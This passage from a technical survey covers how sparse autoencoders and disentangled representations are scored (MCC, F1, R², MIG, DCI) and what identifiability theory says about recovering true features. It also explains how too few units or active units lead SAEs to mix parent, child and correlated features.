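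Chanin's audit scores directions with MCC and firing with F1, and his oracle scores 1 on both. One of his deliberately damaged SAEs shows why both scores are useful. He shuffled its dictionary, so each unit kept its activity but received another unit's direction. The MCC does not change, because the set of directions is the same and MCC ignores order. But most units now fire for one feature and point along another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's F1 would reveal this mismatch, because it uses a unit's direction to decide which feature the unit should detect.

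MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions when only the data change. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features in SynthSAEBench-16k the same standard deviation of firing strength and raised it from 0.5 to 10. MCC improved and F1 fell for every SAE design. They attribute the higher MCC to occasional very strong firings, which make a feature's direction easier to find, and the lower F1 to weak firings, which are hard to tell apart from the interference of other features.

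The paper's definition of activity may account for part of the fall. The mean strengths in this benchmark are 4 to 5 and the standard deviation is 10, so roughly a third of the draws are negative and become zero. A feature still counts as active in these samples, although it adds nothing to the data and so no detector could find it.

In the standard version of the benchmark, errors in when SAE units fire come mostly from the SAEs rather than the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from the true labels, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, so the data contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly. The best SAE reached about 0.88. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they had the labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, whereas an SAE unit counts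 as firing at any value above zero. Allowing the SAEs more active units raised their recall but lowered their precision.

### Correlating the values of variables

MCC gets its name from its original form, which compared values instead of directions. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. The original version calculates the correlation between each true variable and each unit across samples, takes absolute values, and matches them one to one as before. It also works for image models, where a factor such as position has no single direction in pixel space.

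Correlated variables raise this score, a weakness that the version based on directions lacks. Take two true variables a and b with equal variance, and two units that mix them, a + 0.8b and 0.8a + b. If a and b are independent, the MCC is 0.78. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.98, although the mixtures are unchanged. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with artificial encoders whose units were known mixtures of the true variables, so training failures could not affect the result. The MCC of mixed units rose as high as 0.97.

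The number of samples also matters, because random values can correlate by accident. Joshi and colleagues estimate that m random units on n samples reach an MCC of roughly √(2 ln m / n) by chance, which is 0.24 for 4,096 units and 300 samples. This is the same formula as the earlier approximation for the overlap of random directions, with samples in place of dimensions.

They warn that MCC becomes unreliable above about 0.1 units per sample, and report a score of 0.83 for pure noise at 0.5 units per sample. Their formula suggests that this ratio is a poor guide. For 500 units and 1,000 samples, which is also 0.5 units per sample, the formula gives a chance level of only 0.11, so the 0.83 probably comes from a very small sample. They also recommend reporting the score of a random encoder next to the real one, which avoids the problem.

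A one-to-one score can also be too strict. The MCC was about 0.85 when Joshi and colleagues encoded each variable jointly in two units, such as its sine and cosine, and about 0.65 when they used ten units per variable. In both cases the units together determined the variable completely. The same problem arises with the circular features described earlier, which have no single correct unit.

A common alternative is to predict each true variable from all units together by linear regression and report R², the share of the variable's variance that the prediction explains. R² does not change if the units are rotated or otherwise mixed linearly, as long as the mixing can be undone. In the 45-degree rotation of Thurstone's factors, size and shape together predict length and width perfectly, so R² is 1. The MCC is 0.71 if length and width are independent with equal variance.

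The right score depends on what the researcher wants to establish. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of individual variables, and R² where it guarantees recovery only of the space they span. Joshi and colleagues found R² the most robust of the scores they tested, but a high R² does not show whether the axes need rotating, as Thurstone's did.

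Even a low score can mislead if the list of true variables contains redundant entries. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so a model that found only temperature and current would have lost no information. In their tests, R² stayed near 1 when the omitted variable depended on one other variable, but wrongly fell when it depended on two.

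### Scores for image factors

Research on disentangled image models has its own scores. Several start with a table of how strongly each entry of the code is related to each factor, and then summarise the table in one number.

**Mutual information gap (MIG).** Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, MIG takes the code entry with the most information about it and the entry with the second most, and divides the difference by the factor's total uncertainty (its entropy). The score is the average over factors:

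MIG = average over factors k of (I_best,k − I_second,k) / H_k

**DCI disentanglement.** DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. Researchers train a classifier, usually a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from the code, and record how important each code entry was for the prediction. If a share p_k of an entry's importance belongs to factor k, and there are K factors, the entry scores

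1 + p₁ log_K p₁ + … + p_K log_K p_K

An entry scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The final score is an average over entries, with more weight on those that matter more. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, which scores 1 if only one entry matters for it.

**Modularity.** This score also asks whether each entry depends on one factor only, but uses mutual information. For an entry whose largest mutual information is I_max,

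modularity = 1 − (sum of the squared information about all other factors) / ((K − 1) × I_max²)

Suppose there are five factors, as in dSprites, and two code entries each contain the same information about size and nothing else. Both entries have a DCI disentanglement and modularity of 1, but size contributes 0 to the MIG because the two most informative entries are equally informative about it. Now suppose one entry is equally informative about size and horizontal position, and no other entry is informative about either. Its DCI disentanglement is 0.57 and its modularity is 0.75, but the MIG does not penalize the mixing.

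Two further scores, named after the BetaVAE and FactorVAE models, use the drawing program to generate batches of images in which one factor stays fixed and the others vary. A simple classifier then predicts from the code which factor was fixed. For the FactorVAE score, the classifier's prediction is based on which code entry varies least within the batch.

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues compared six scores on more than 12,000 trained models across seven datasets. All the scores except modularity ranked the models similarly on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, but agreed only mildly on the other four datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

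The remaining disagreement was large enough to affect which training settings looked best. Locatello and colleagues chose the settings with the highest value on one score and compared a new run using them with a randomly selected model. The new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when judged by the same score on the same dataset, but in only 62.6% when judged by a different score.

A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), shows that even MIG and DCI disentanglement, which usually agree closely, can rank models differently. In its example, two models trained on Shapes3D have codes that look about equally well separated. The first model has the higher MIG (0.66 against 0.33), but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

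Part of the usual agreement between the scores comes from how they build their tables. When Locatello and colleagues computed the summaries from the same table, MIG agreed more closely with DCI completeness than with DCI disentanglement. This fits the definitions, since MIG and completeness both depend on whether a factor is spread over several entries, while disentanglement depends on whether an entry mixes several factors.

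## What the data and the objective can determine in principle

Poor recovery is sometimes unavoidable because a different set of variables would have produced exactly the same data. Identifiability theory is the study of when this happens.

### Identifiability

A statistical model has parameters θ, such as feature directions and firing rates, and each setting of θ gives a probability distribution P_θ over possible data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call the model identifiable if

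P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

A model is identifiable if different parameters θ never lead to the same data distribution P_θ. Researchers usually relax this to allow harmless differences in order, sign or scale. The definition doesn't depend on the training method or the number of samples. A researcher with unlimited data would learn only P_θ, so more data cannot separate two parameter settings that share it.

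Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a computer that draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is 69% both for μ = 1 and σ = 2 and for μ = 2 and σ = 4. No number of tosses would show which of these two settings the computer used.

Factors that follow bell curves have the same problem. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

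(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The rotation preserves distances, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the data are a linear mixture of z₁ and z₂, they are also a linear mixture of u₁ and u₂, which have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. But each rotated variable has a correlation of only 0.71 with its source, so a model that learned u₁ and u₂ would have an MCC of 0.71 despite fitting the data perfectly.

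For Thurstone's boxes, the argument was only that rotation leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Here it leaves the whole distribution unchanged, so no statistic of the data can distinguish the true axes from rotated ones. An assumption about the loadings, such as Thurstone's zeros, still could. Variational autoencoders usually use this same bell curve as their reference distribution, so matching it is not enough to identify the true axes.

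### Linear mixtures of variables that are not Gaussian

The Gaussian distribution is the exception. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are instead uniform between −1 and 1, so the data points fill a square. After the 45-degree turn, the square stands on one corner. The rotated variables are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. When u₁ has its largest value, √2, both z₁ and z₂ must be 1, so u₂ must be 0, whereas when u₁ is 0, u₂ can be anywhere between −√2 and √2. A method that looks for independent variables would therefore reject the rotated axes.

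Comon proved in 1994 that independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the sources up to order, sign and scale if they are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the mixing is linear and invertible. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains this result using the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under this theorem, two different weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) traces this line of theory back to theorems about the Gaussian distribution from the 1930s. Informally, adding independent variables tends to produce a more Gaussian distribution, so the least Gaussian directions in the data are likely to be the unmixed sources.

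This form of ICA assumes as many measurements as sources, but in superposition there are fewer measurements than sources. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), two Gaussian sources prevent identification in this case too. Even when the data determine the mixing directions, they may not determine the value of each source in each sample, because there are more unknowns than equations.

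### Nonlinear mixtures and the Locatello theorem

Independence is not enough to identify the sources if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a 1999 construction by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that takes any two random variables x₁ and x₂ and builds a function of both that is independent of x₁. For instance, if x₁ is height and x₂ is weight, the function can be a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, and together the two determine weight, so they qualify as independent sources of the data. Starting from weight gives a different pair that also qualifies. Requiring the sources to be non-Gaussian does not remove this ambiguity.

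Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this for disentangled representations. Let z have two or more independent entries with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. (Formally, all the partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ are nonzero almost everywhere.) The proof constructs f in four steps:

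1. Replace each entry of z by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has that percentile on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. This mixes the entries but, as above, leaves their distribution unchanged.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 to return to the original scale.

For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values (0.9, 0.5), step 2 gives 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and −0.91, and step 4 gives (0.82, 0.18). Changing only the first factor, to 0.5, moves the output to (0.5, 0.5), so both entries change. Each new entry has a correlation of 0.69 with the corresponding original factor.

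Suppose a program g draws an image from z. A second program could take f(z) as its input, undo f, and draw with g. Both programs produce the same images with the same probabilities. A method that is given only the images learns the same representation in both cases, so that representation must be entangled with respect to the factors of at least one program.

The theorem is consistent with the result for linear ICA. When the factors are uniform, undoing f is a nonlinear operation, so the second program would not be a linear mixture, and ICA excludes it by assumption. An assumption could also exclude the second program for images. Turning one of its dials might change an object's size, position and colour all at once, so a method biased towards simpler programs might settle on g instead. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery needs such a bias in the method and data that suit that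 bias. Whether the biases of existing methods are good enough is an empirical question, which they addressed by training their 12,000 models.

Their theorem also doesn't rule out recovery from additional information. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that nonlinear mixtures become identifiable when the data are time series with suitable structure, or when each sample comes with an observed variable, such as a class label, that changes the distribution of the sources.

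The theorem applies only to continuous, independent factors, and the factors in dSprites are discrete. A simpler argument works for dSprites. Every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so reassigning the combinations to different images leaves the factors independent and the set of images unchanged.

### Why sparsity helps

SAEs assume that the data are a linear mixture of more features than there are dimensions. If there are three features in two dimensions and only one feature is active at a time, the data lie on three rays from the origin. A dictionary that uses one unit per sample can reconstruct the data only if it has a unit along each ray, so the data determine the features' directions.

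If two features are active at a time in a space of more than two dimensions, each sample lies in the plane spanned by its two features. The plane of features 1 and 2 and the plane of features 1 and 3 meet in a line along the direction of feature 1, so features need to occur in varied combinations. If features 1 and 2 were only ever active together, the data would determine only their shared plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane would fit equally well. Their relative strengths also have to vary. If feature 1 were always twice as strong as feature 2, their samples would lie on a single ray, and one unit could replace both.

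Even if the directions are known, the data may not determine the code. If two codes z and z′, each with at most k active entries, give the same data under a dictionary D, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, the two codes must be identical. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) calls this independence requirement the spark condition. The earlier generator example, with three features in two dimensions, fails the condition because two features were active at once, so the wrong pair of features could reproduce the sample exactly.

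Reconstruction is rarely exact, so researchers often use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. For comparing two codes, s is 2k. The property requires every group of s directions to be close to perpendicular, and δ measures how far from perpendicular they are. If it holds with δ below 1, a change in the code changes the data by at least √(1 − δ) times as much, so codes that differ a lot cannot give nearly the same data.

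For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, ‖Dz‖² equals z₁² + z₂² + 2cz₁z₂, and the smallest possible δ is |c|. If c is 0.8, raising one strength by 1 and lowering the other by 1 produces a change with squared length 2 in the code but only 0.4 in the data.

Low overlap between pairs gives only a weak guarantee of the property for larger groups, bounding δ by s − 1 times the largest cosine similarity. SynthSAEBench-16k has about 34 active features per sample, so s is about 68, and a similarity of 0.15 gives a bound of 10, which is too large to be useful. Typical groups do much better. A standard estimate for 68 random directions in 768 dimensions puts ‖Dz‖² between about 0.49 and 1.68 times ‖z‖², so an error in the data corresponds to an error in the code at most 1.4 times as large. For the 100-dimensional data of Korznikov and colleagues, with about 20 active features per sample,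 the lower limit is about 0.14 and the factor is 2.7. The true codes there are harder to recover accurately, but the overlap alone does not make them ambiguous for typical groups.

All of this assumes that the vectors an SAE receives are linear sums of features. Zhou and Klindt study when training would produce such vectors, using a network that predicts labels whose true probabilities depend on the hidden variables through n′ independent weighted sums. They prove that, at the optimum, if the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions, the part of it that affects the predictions is linear in the hidden variables. If the hidden variables are also sparse and the true weights satisfy the spark condition, the representation satisfies it too, and a method that learns sparse sums can in principle recover each variable.

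With fewer than n′ dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. In a test with n′ = 8, Zhou and Klindt found that a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one below 8 dimensions, while both had nearly zero loss with 8 or more. Nobody knows n′ for a language model, so the theorem does not show whether its activations are linear sums.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

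Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, study data that a dictionary of M features describes exactly, with at most K features active at a time. They assume that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and that every combination of K features occurs with enough variety in the features' strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same isometry requirement can describe the data exactly with fewer than K active units, or with M units and at most K active. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active units for some inputs.

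Their example is someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word on most days. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word that cancels the sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

No dataset could literally satisfy the variety assumption, because choosing 34 features out of 16,384 allows more than 10¹⁰⁴ combinations. A theorem that relies on this assumption is about the distribution behind the data and doesn't give the number of samples needed.

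SAEs usually have fewer units than there are features, and Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. Let T(m) be the combined firing rate of all features beyond the m most frequent ones. A dictionary with m units recovers every feature whose own firing rate exceeds a constant times T(m), provided its loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible. Both the direction and the firing pattern can be recovered to any chosen accuracy below 1, although higher accuracy may need a larger constant. Every feature must sometimes be active without each other feature, and the dictionary must use the right number of active units. (If it uses too few, the true dictionary can stop being optimal.)

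If firing rates fall with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the number of units in the dictionary. For a dictionary of 10,000 units, it might cover only about 100 features. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations and believe that a stronger theorem is possible.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves a different uniqueness theorem, which does not assume a known number of features. In it, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) require four things:

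- Each sample has only a few active features, and this number does not grow with the total n.
- Features are reasonably strong on average when they are active.
- Among the samples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is well below 1/√n.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.

If another dictionary and code reproduce the data and meet the same conditions, that dictionary must then contain nearly the same directions, or split some of them into several directions that add up to the original. Splitting is possible because the other dictionary may be larger.

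### Parents and children

Theorems that require features to occur separately exclude hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "labrador" is active only when its parent "dog" is. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that does not depend on how the data were generated. It studies the usual loss, squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, but allows the best possible code for each sample instead of requiring an encoder to compute it.

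The condition holds because no small change to the codes can lower the loss at an optimum. For two units, it uses the centered strength of unit 2 (its strength minus its average), divided by the size of the most negative centered value. At any optimum, the negative of the cosine similarity between the two directions must lie within the range of this rescaled strength when unit 1 is off. For more units, a vector of similarities must lie in the convex hull of the corresponding points, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

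Suppose unit 2 is active in 10% of samples, always with strength 1. The quantity is −1 when the unit is off and 9 when it is on. If unit 2 is sometimes on and sometimes off while unit 1 is off, the quantity ranges from −1 to 9, which allows any angle between the directions. But if unit 2 is a child of unit 1, it is always off when unit 1 is off. The quantity can then only be −1, so the cosine similarity must be 1 and the two directions must be identical.

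An optimal dictionary under this loss therefore never contains both a parent and a child with separate directions, even if the generator does. Dorrell uses this to explain feature absorption, which makes the parent's and child's units mutually exclusive, as the condition allows. In feature splitting, the parent's unit disappears and each subcategory gets its own.

If a child feature such as "labrador" has no unit of its own, the optimal unit for its parent, "dog", tilts towards the labrador direction, even when the two true directions are perpendicular. An SAE with fewer units than features could therefore have slightly wrong directions at the optimum, even for the features it represents.

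Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not show that a dictionary is the true one. An SAE trained on GPT-2-small had no violations of these conditions among 14 million pairs of units.

Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about hierarchies because their objective limits the number of active units and has no penalty on strength. They assume that exactly one child is active whenever its parent is. A sufficiently large dictionary then recovers when the parent and each child are active, under a firing-rate condition like the one above. It may not recover the child's direction, as the following identity shows. Let the parent have strength p and direction a, and the child strength c and direction b. For any λ ≥ 0,

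pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa)

Both sides give the same data with two active units, and each unit is active in the same samples as before. If a and b are perpendicular and λ is 0.5, the child's new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the true one. This solution could therefore have a perfect score on a metric based on firing, such as F1, but a lower MCC. So whether a hierarchy can be recovered depends on both the objective and the score.

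### A known dictionary can leave the code undetermined

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that learning the same dictionary every time doesn't guarantee the same code. They construct a dictionary for which any continuous encoder with at most k active units has an alternative that reconstructs every input just as well but uses different units for some inputs.

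The construction uses the same idea as the earlier two-dimensional example, where two different pairs of directions reproduced the same sample. All its directions lie in a k-dimensional space, which violates the spark condition. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs learn them in practice.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes. They replace the restricted isometry property, which is impractical to check for every group of directions, with an approximate version. It considers only the groups that arise by combining the active units of two random samples. The other conditions are:

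- Both SAEs have a small reconstruction error on almost every input.
- For each unit, some pairs of samples have only that unit in common, and no two units always occur together.
- The strengths of the active units vary freely over some range, whichever units are active.

The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from an OpenAI model. They found that the original assumption about the strengths was too weak and replaced it with the one above.

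Like the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues, this one guarantees that SAEs agree with each other, but not that they are correct. Synthetic data allow a stronger conclusion if the true dictionary and code satisfy the theorem's conditions. The true dictionary and code can then replace one of the two SAEs in the theorem, so the other SAE must be close to them.

### Recovery by an SAE's own encoder and training

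An SAE computes its code in a single step, which causes errors that a better code could avoid. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions in its encoder and decoder. They assume that the true features are active independently of each other. They prove that the true dictionary is optimal as the probability that a feature is active approaches zero, as long as no two of its directions have a positive cosine similarity. If the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features, the true dictionary is also the only optimum, apart from the order of the units. In this limit, almost every sample with any active features has only one, so there is no interference.

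The requirement on the directions limits the theorem to at most two features per dimension, because at most 2D directions in D dimensions can have no positive pairwise similarities.

When several features are active, even an SAE with the true dictionary can return the wrong code. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features in two dimensions have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is still perfect because opposite features cancel, and no method could tell 1.0 and 0.8 apart from 0.2 and 0 without further assumptions. The ambiguity is therefore in the data, although Cui and colleagues treat the result as a failure of SAEs. In their second example, three features at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Here the reconstruction is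 wrong too, although strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have reproduced the data exactly.

These results describe the optimum but not how to reach it. Chen and colleagues prove recovery for an actual training procedure, a modified form of a method they call bias adaptation. Each unit has a fixed negative offset, so it is active only when its direction matches the sample well. At every step, the unit's direction moves towards a weighted sum of the samples, with the most weight on those that match it best, and is then rescaled to length 1. A unit that happens to start near one feature responds mainly to samples containing that feature, so it moves closer to the feature.

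For data that meet the four conditions, with random feature directions, fairly even firing rates and a suitable offset, every feature very probably ends up with a unit pointing almost exactly at it after a fixed number of steps. The proof simplifies training by making each unit's output vanishingly small, so that the units do not affect one another.

Under this simplification, units don't interact, so the only way to cover every feature is to start with so many random units that each feature has one nearby. If three equally strong features are active per sample and each unit fires on 1% of samples, the theory requires about a million units per feature. Chen and colleagues used at most about three per feature in their experiments, where the units did interact. When units interact and one has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for that feature, so the other units get a weaker training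 signal to learn it again.

The co-occurrence condition matched the experiments better. With n = 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or 0.0625.

### How theorems and tests divide the work

A theorem covers every dataset that meets its assumptions, including datasets nobody has generated. A test covers only the cases that somebody ran, but it includes the encoder, the optimiser and a finite number of samples. SynthSAEBench-16k shows why both are needed, since it falls outside the theorems that guarantee recovery:

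| Theorem | Requirement | SynthSAEBench-16k |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues: the true dictionary is optimal | Rarely more than one active feature; at most 1,536 features in 768 dimensions | About 34 active features; 16,384 in total |
| Chen and colleagues: training recovers every feature | Each feature occurs in well under 0.8% of any other's samples | A parent occurs in all of its child's samples |
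| Peng and colleagues: 4,096 units recover the frequent features | Firing rate above a constant times 9 | Highest configured rate is 0.4 |
| Nelson and colleagues: two SAEs nearly agree | Reconstruction error near zero | About nine active features per sample have no unit |

Recovery may still be possible on the benchmark, because the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Chen and colleagues found successful settings that their theory does not cover. But we can only find out how well SAEs do on the benchmark by testing them, and we cannot use theory to rule out any of the possible causes of a poor score.

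Under the Locatello impossibility theorem, a variational autoencoder can recover the factors of dSprites only if its biases suit that dataset. A good score on dSprites therefore might not carry over to another dataset.

Theory can also make a test easier to interpret, because if the data meet the conditions for a unique answer, a failure must come from the objective, the encoder or the training. Nelson and colleagues generated such data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time and no noise. An SAE with the usual single-step encoder had a mean squared error of 0.318 on inputs scaled to length 1. An encoder that refined its code over five steps reduced this to 0.001, so the single step was the main obstacle. Nelson and colleagues compared the trained dictionaries only with each other, not with the true one. But the true dictionary has no error on these data,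 so by their theorem a trained dictionary with almost no error is probably close to it.

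## When the objective scores a wrong answer above the true one

Comparing an oracle's loss with the trained model's on the same data can show that the objective, rather than the training, caused a wrong answer. A second test is to start training from the oracle. If the model moves away from it and the loss falls, the error isn't a failure to find the true answer, because training began there.

The comparison is fair only if the oracle has the same constraints as the trained model, and an oracle that copies its activations from the generator does not. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead uses a ground-truth SAE whose encoder and decoder are both built from the true directions, and which can have no more active units than the trained SAE. Training could have reached this model, so if its loss is higher than the trained SAE's, the objective is at fault.

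### One unit for a parent and its child

The smallest example has one unit and two features, a parent f₁ and a child f₂. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The parent is active alone with probability p and together with the child with probability q. The child is never active alone. The unit is tied, meaning it encodes and decodes with the same direction, and it has no offsets. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) plots the loss for this case, which is also simple enough to solve by hand.

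Write the unit's direction as cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂, so that θ is its tilt away from the parent. The squared error for a sample x is its squared length minus the square of its dot product with the unit. For the parent alone this is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ. For parent and child together it is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², or 1 − sin 2θ. The average loss is therefore

L(θ) = p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

Its slope is p sin 2θ − 2q cos 2θ, which is zero when

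tan 2θ = 2q/p

At the true direction, where θ is 0, the slope is −2q. Training that starts there will move away from it however rare the child is, but the size of the tilt depends on how often the child accompanies the parent:

| Parent alone (p) | Both (q) | Best tilt | Cosine with parent | Loss at best tilt | Loss at true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.01 | 1.5° | 1.000 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 |
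| 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.8° | 0.957 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.7° | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 40.3° | 0.763 | 0.046 | 0.300 |

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the wrong direction's loss is 30% lower than the true direction's. A recovery count with a cut-off of 0.9 would still include this unit, because its cosine with the parent is 0.957. The cut-off of 0.99 from the K-SVD test would exclude it. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, even a cut-off of 0.8 would exclude the unit.

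A sparsity penalty hardly helps. Chanin and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.1 to the second and fourth cases in the table and saw no change in the best direction. The calculated change in tilt is less than 0.2 degrees.

The best direction here is the first principal component of the data, measured from the origin. Like Thurstone's first axis, it runs through the middle of the data instead of along one of the variables.

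### Too few units

Chanin and colleagues call this tilt feature hedging. They also trained standard one-unit SAEs, with offsets and a separate encoder, on two features in 50 dimensions. In one dataset, the parent was active alone in 20% of samples and with its child in 5%. The trained unit contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the formula's ratio of 0.24.

They then relaxed the hierarchy to find out which relationships between features cause hedging:

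- **Independent features.** The unit learned f₁ correctly. The decoder offset took on the direction of f₂ with a strength of 0.2, which is that feature's average.
- **Positive correlation.** f₂ was active in 20% of samples with f₁ and 10% of samples without it. The unit tilted towards f₂ when the sparsity penalty was weak, but not when it was strong.
- **Negative correlation.** With these two percentages swapped, the unit tilted away from f₂, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

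The offset explains why independent features did no harm. It adds the same vector to every reconstruction, so it can supply the average of a feature that has no unit. Only the feature's variation around that average is left to reconstruct. If this variation is unrelated to f₁, tilting the unit cannot reduce the error.

The penalty prevented only the positive tilt because a unit that contains some of f₂ also fires when f₂ occurs alone, which increases the penalty. A negative tilt causes no extra firing. In a strict hierarchy, a positive tilt causes none either, because the child never occurs alone.

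With two units instead of one, the SAEs recovered both features exactly under either correlation, even with a weak penalty, so the shortage of units caused the error.

SAEs for language models probably have fewer units than there are features, so they should hedge too. To test this without knowing the true features, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old unit had contained part of a feature that now has its own unit, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old units' directions changed along the new units' directions, and subtracted the change along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, narrow SAEs hedged much more than wide ones, but there was some hedging at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536 units.

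In one case they added a single unit, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old unit that lost the most in this direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute that introduces such links. The old unit seems to have represented a parent feature and lost the part of the child feature it had contained.

SynthSAEBench-16k also deliberately has fewer units than features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the resulting mixtures as the problem that better SAEs should solve. When they strengthened the correlations in the benchmark, explained variance rose for every SAE design except one, but F1 fell slightly.

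### Too few active units

An SAE with a unit for every feature can still mix features if too few units are allowed to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest code entries across a batch of samples instead of within each sample. This lets the researcher set the average L0 to any value, including fractions.

The smaller experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the ground-truth SAE. The units for the other four features moved away from the true directions and gained a positive component of the first feature, but no components of one another.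 When the correlation was −0.4, the component of the first feature was negative.

The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger, whether positive or negative, and vanished at zero correlation. It also grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the units hardly resembled the true features. These features were perpendicular, so overlap between their directions did not cause the mixing. The same pattern appeared when the researchers allowed some overlap.

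The larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing rates that fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but the stated rates add up to only 9.9. A highest rate of 0.39 would give 11, so the 0.345 may be a slip. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every unit mixed features, and the units for common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some units mixed features but many were correct.

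On 100,000 samples, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, which was 44% lower than the ground-truth SAE's 4.88 at the same L0, even though its dictionary was wrong.

Part of this gap may come from offsets rather than mixing. The ground-truth SAE has no offsets, whereas the trained one could use its offset to supply the average of the features it left out. By a rough estimate, this would account for less than half of the gap. The five-feature run is clearer evidence of mixing because it shows the directions themselves moving.

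#### Why the true dictionary is unstable

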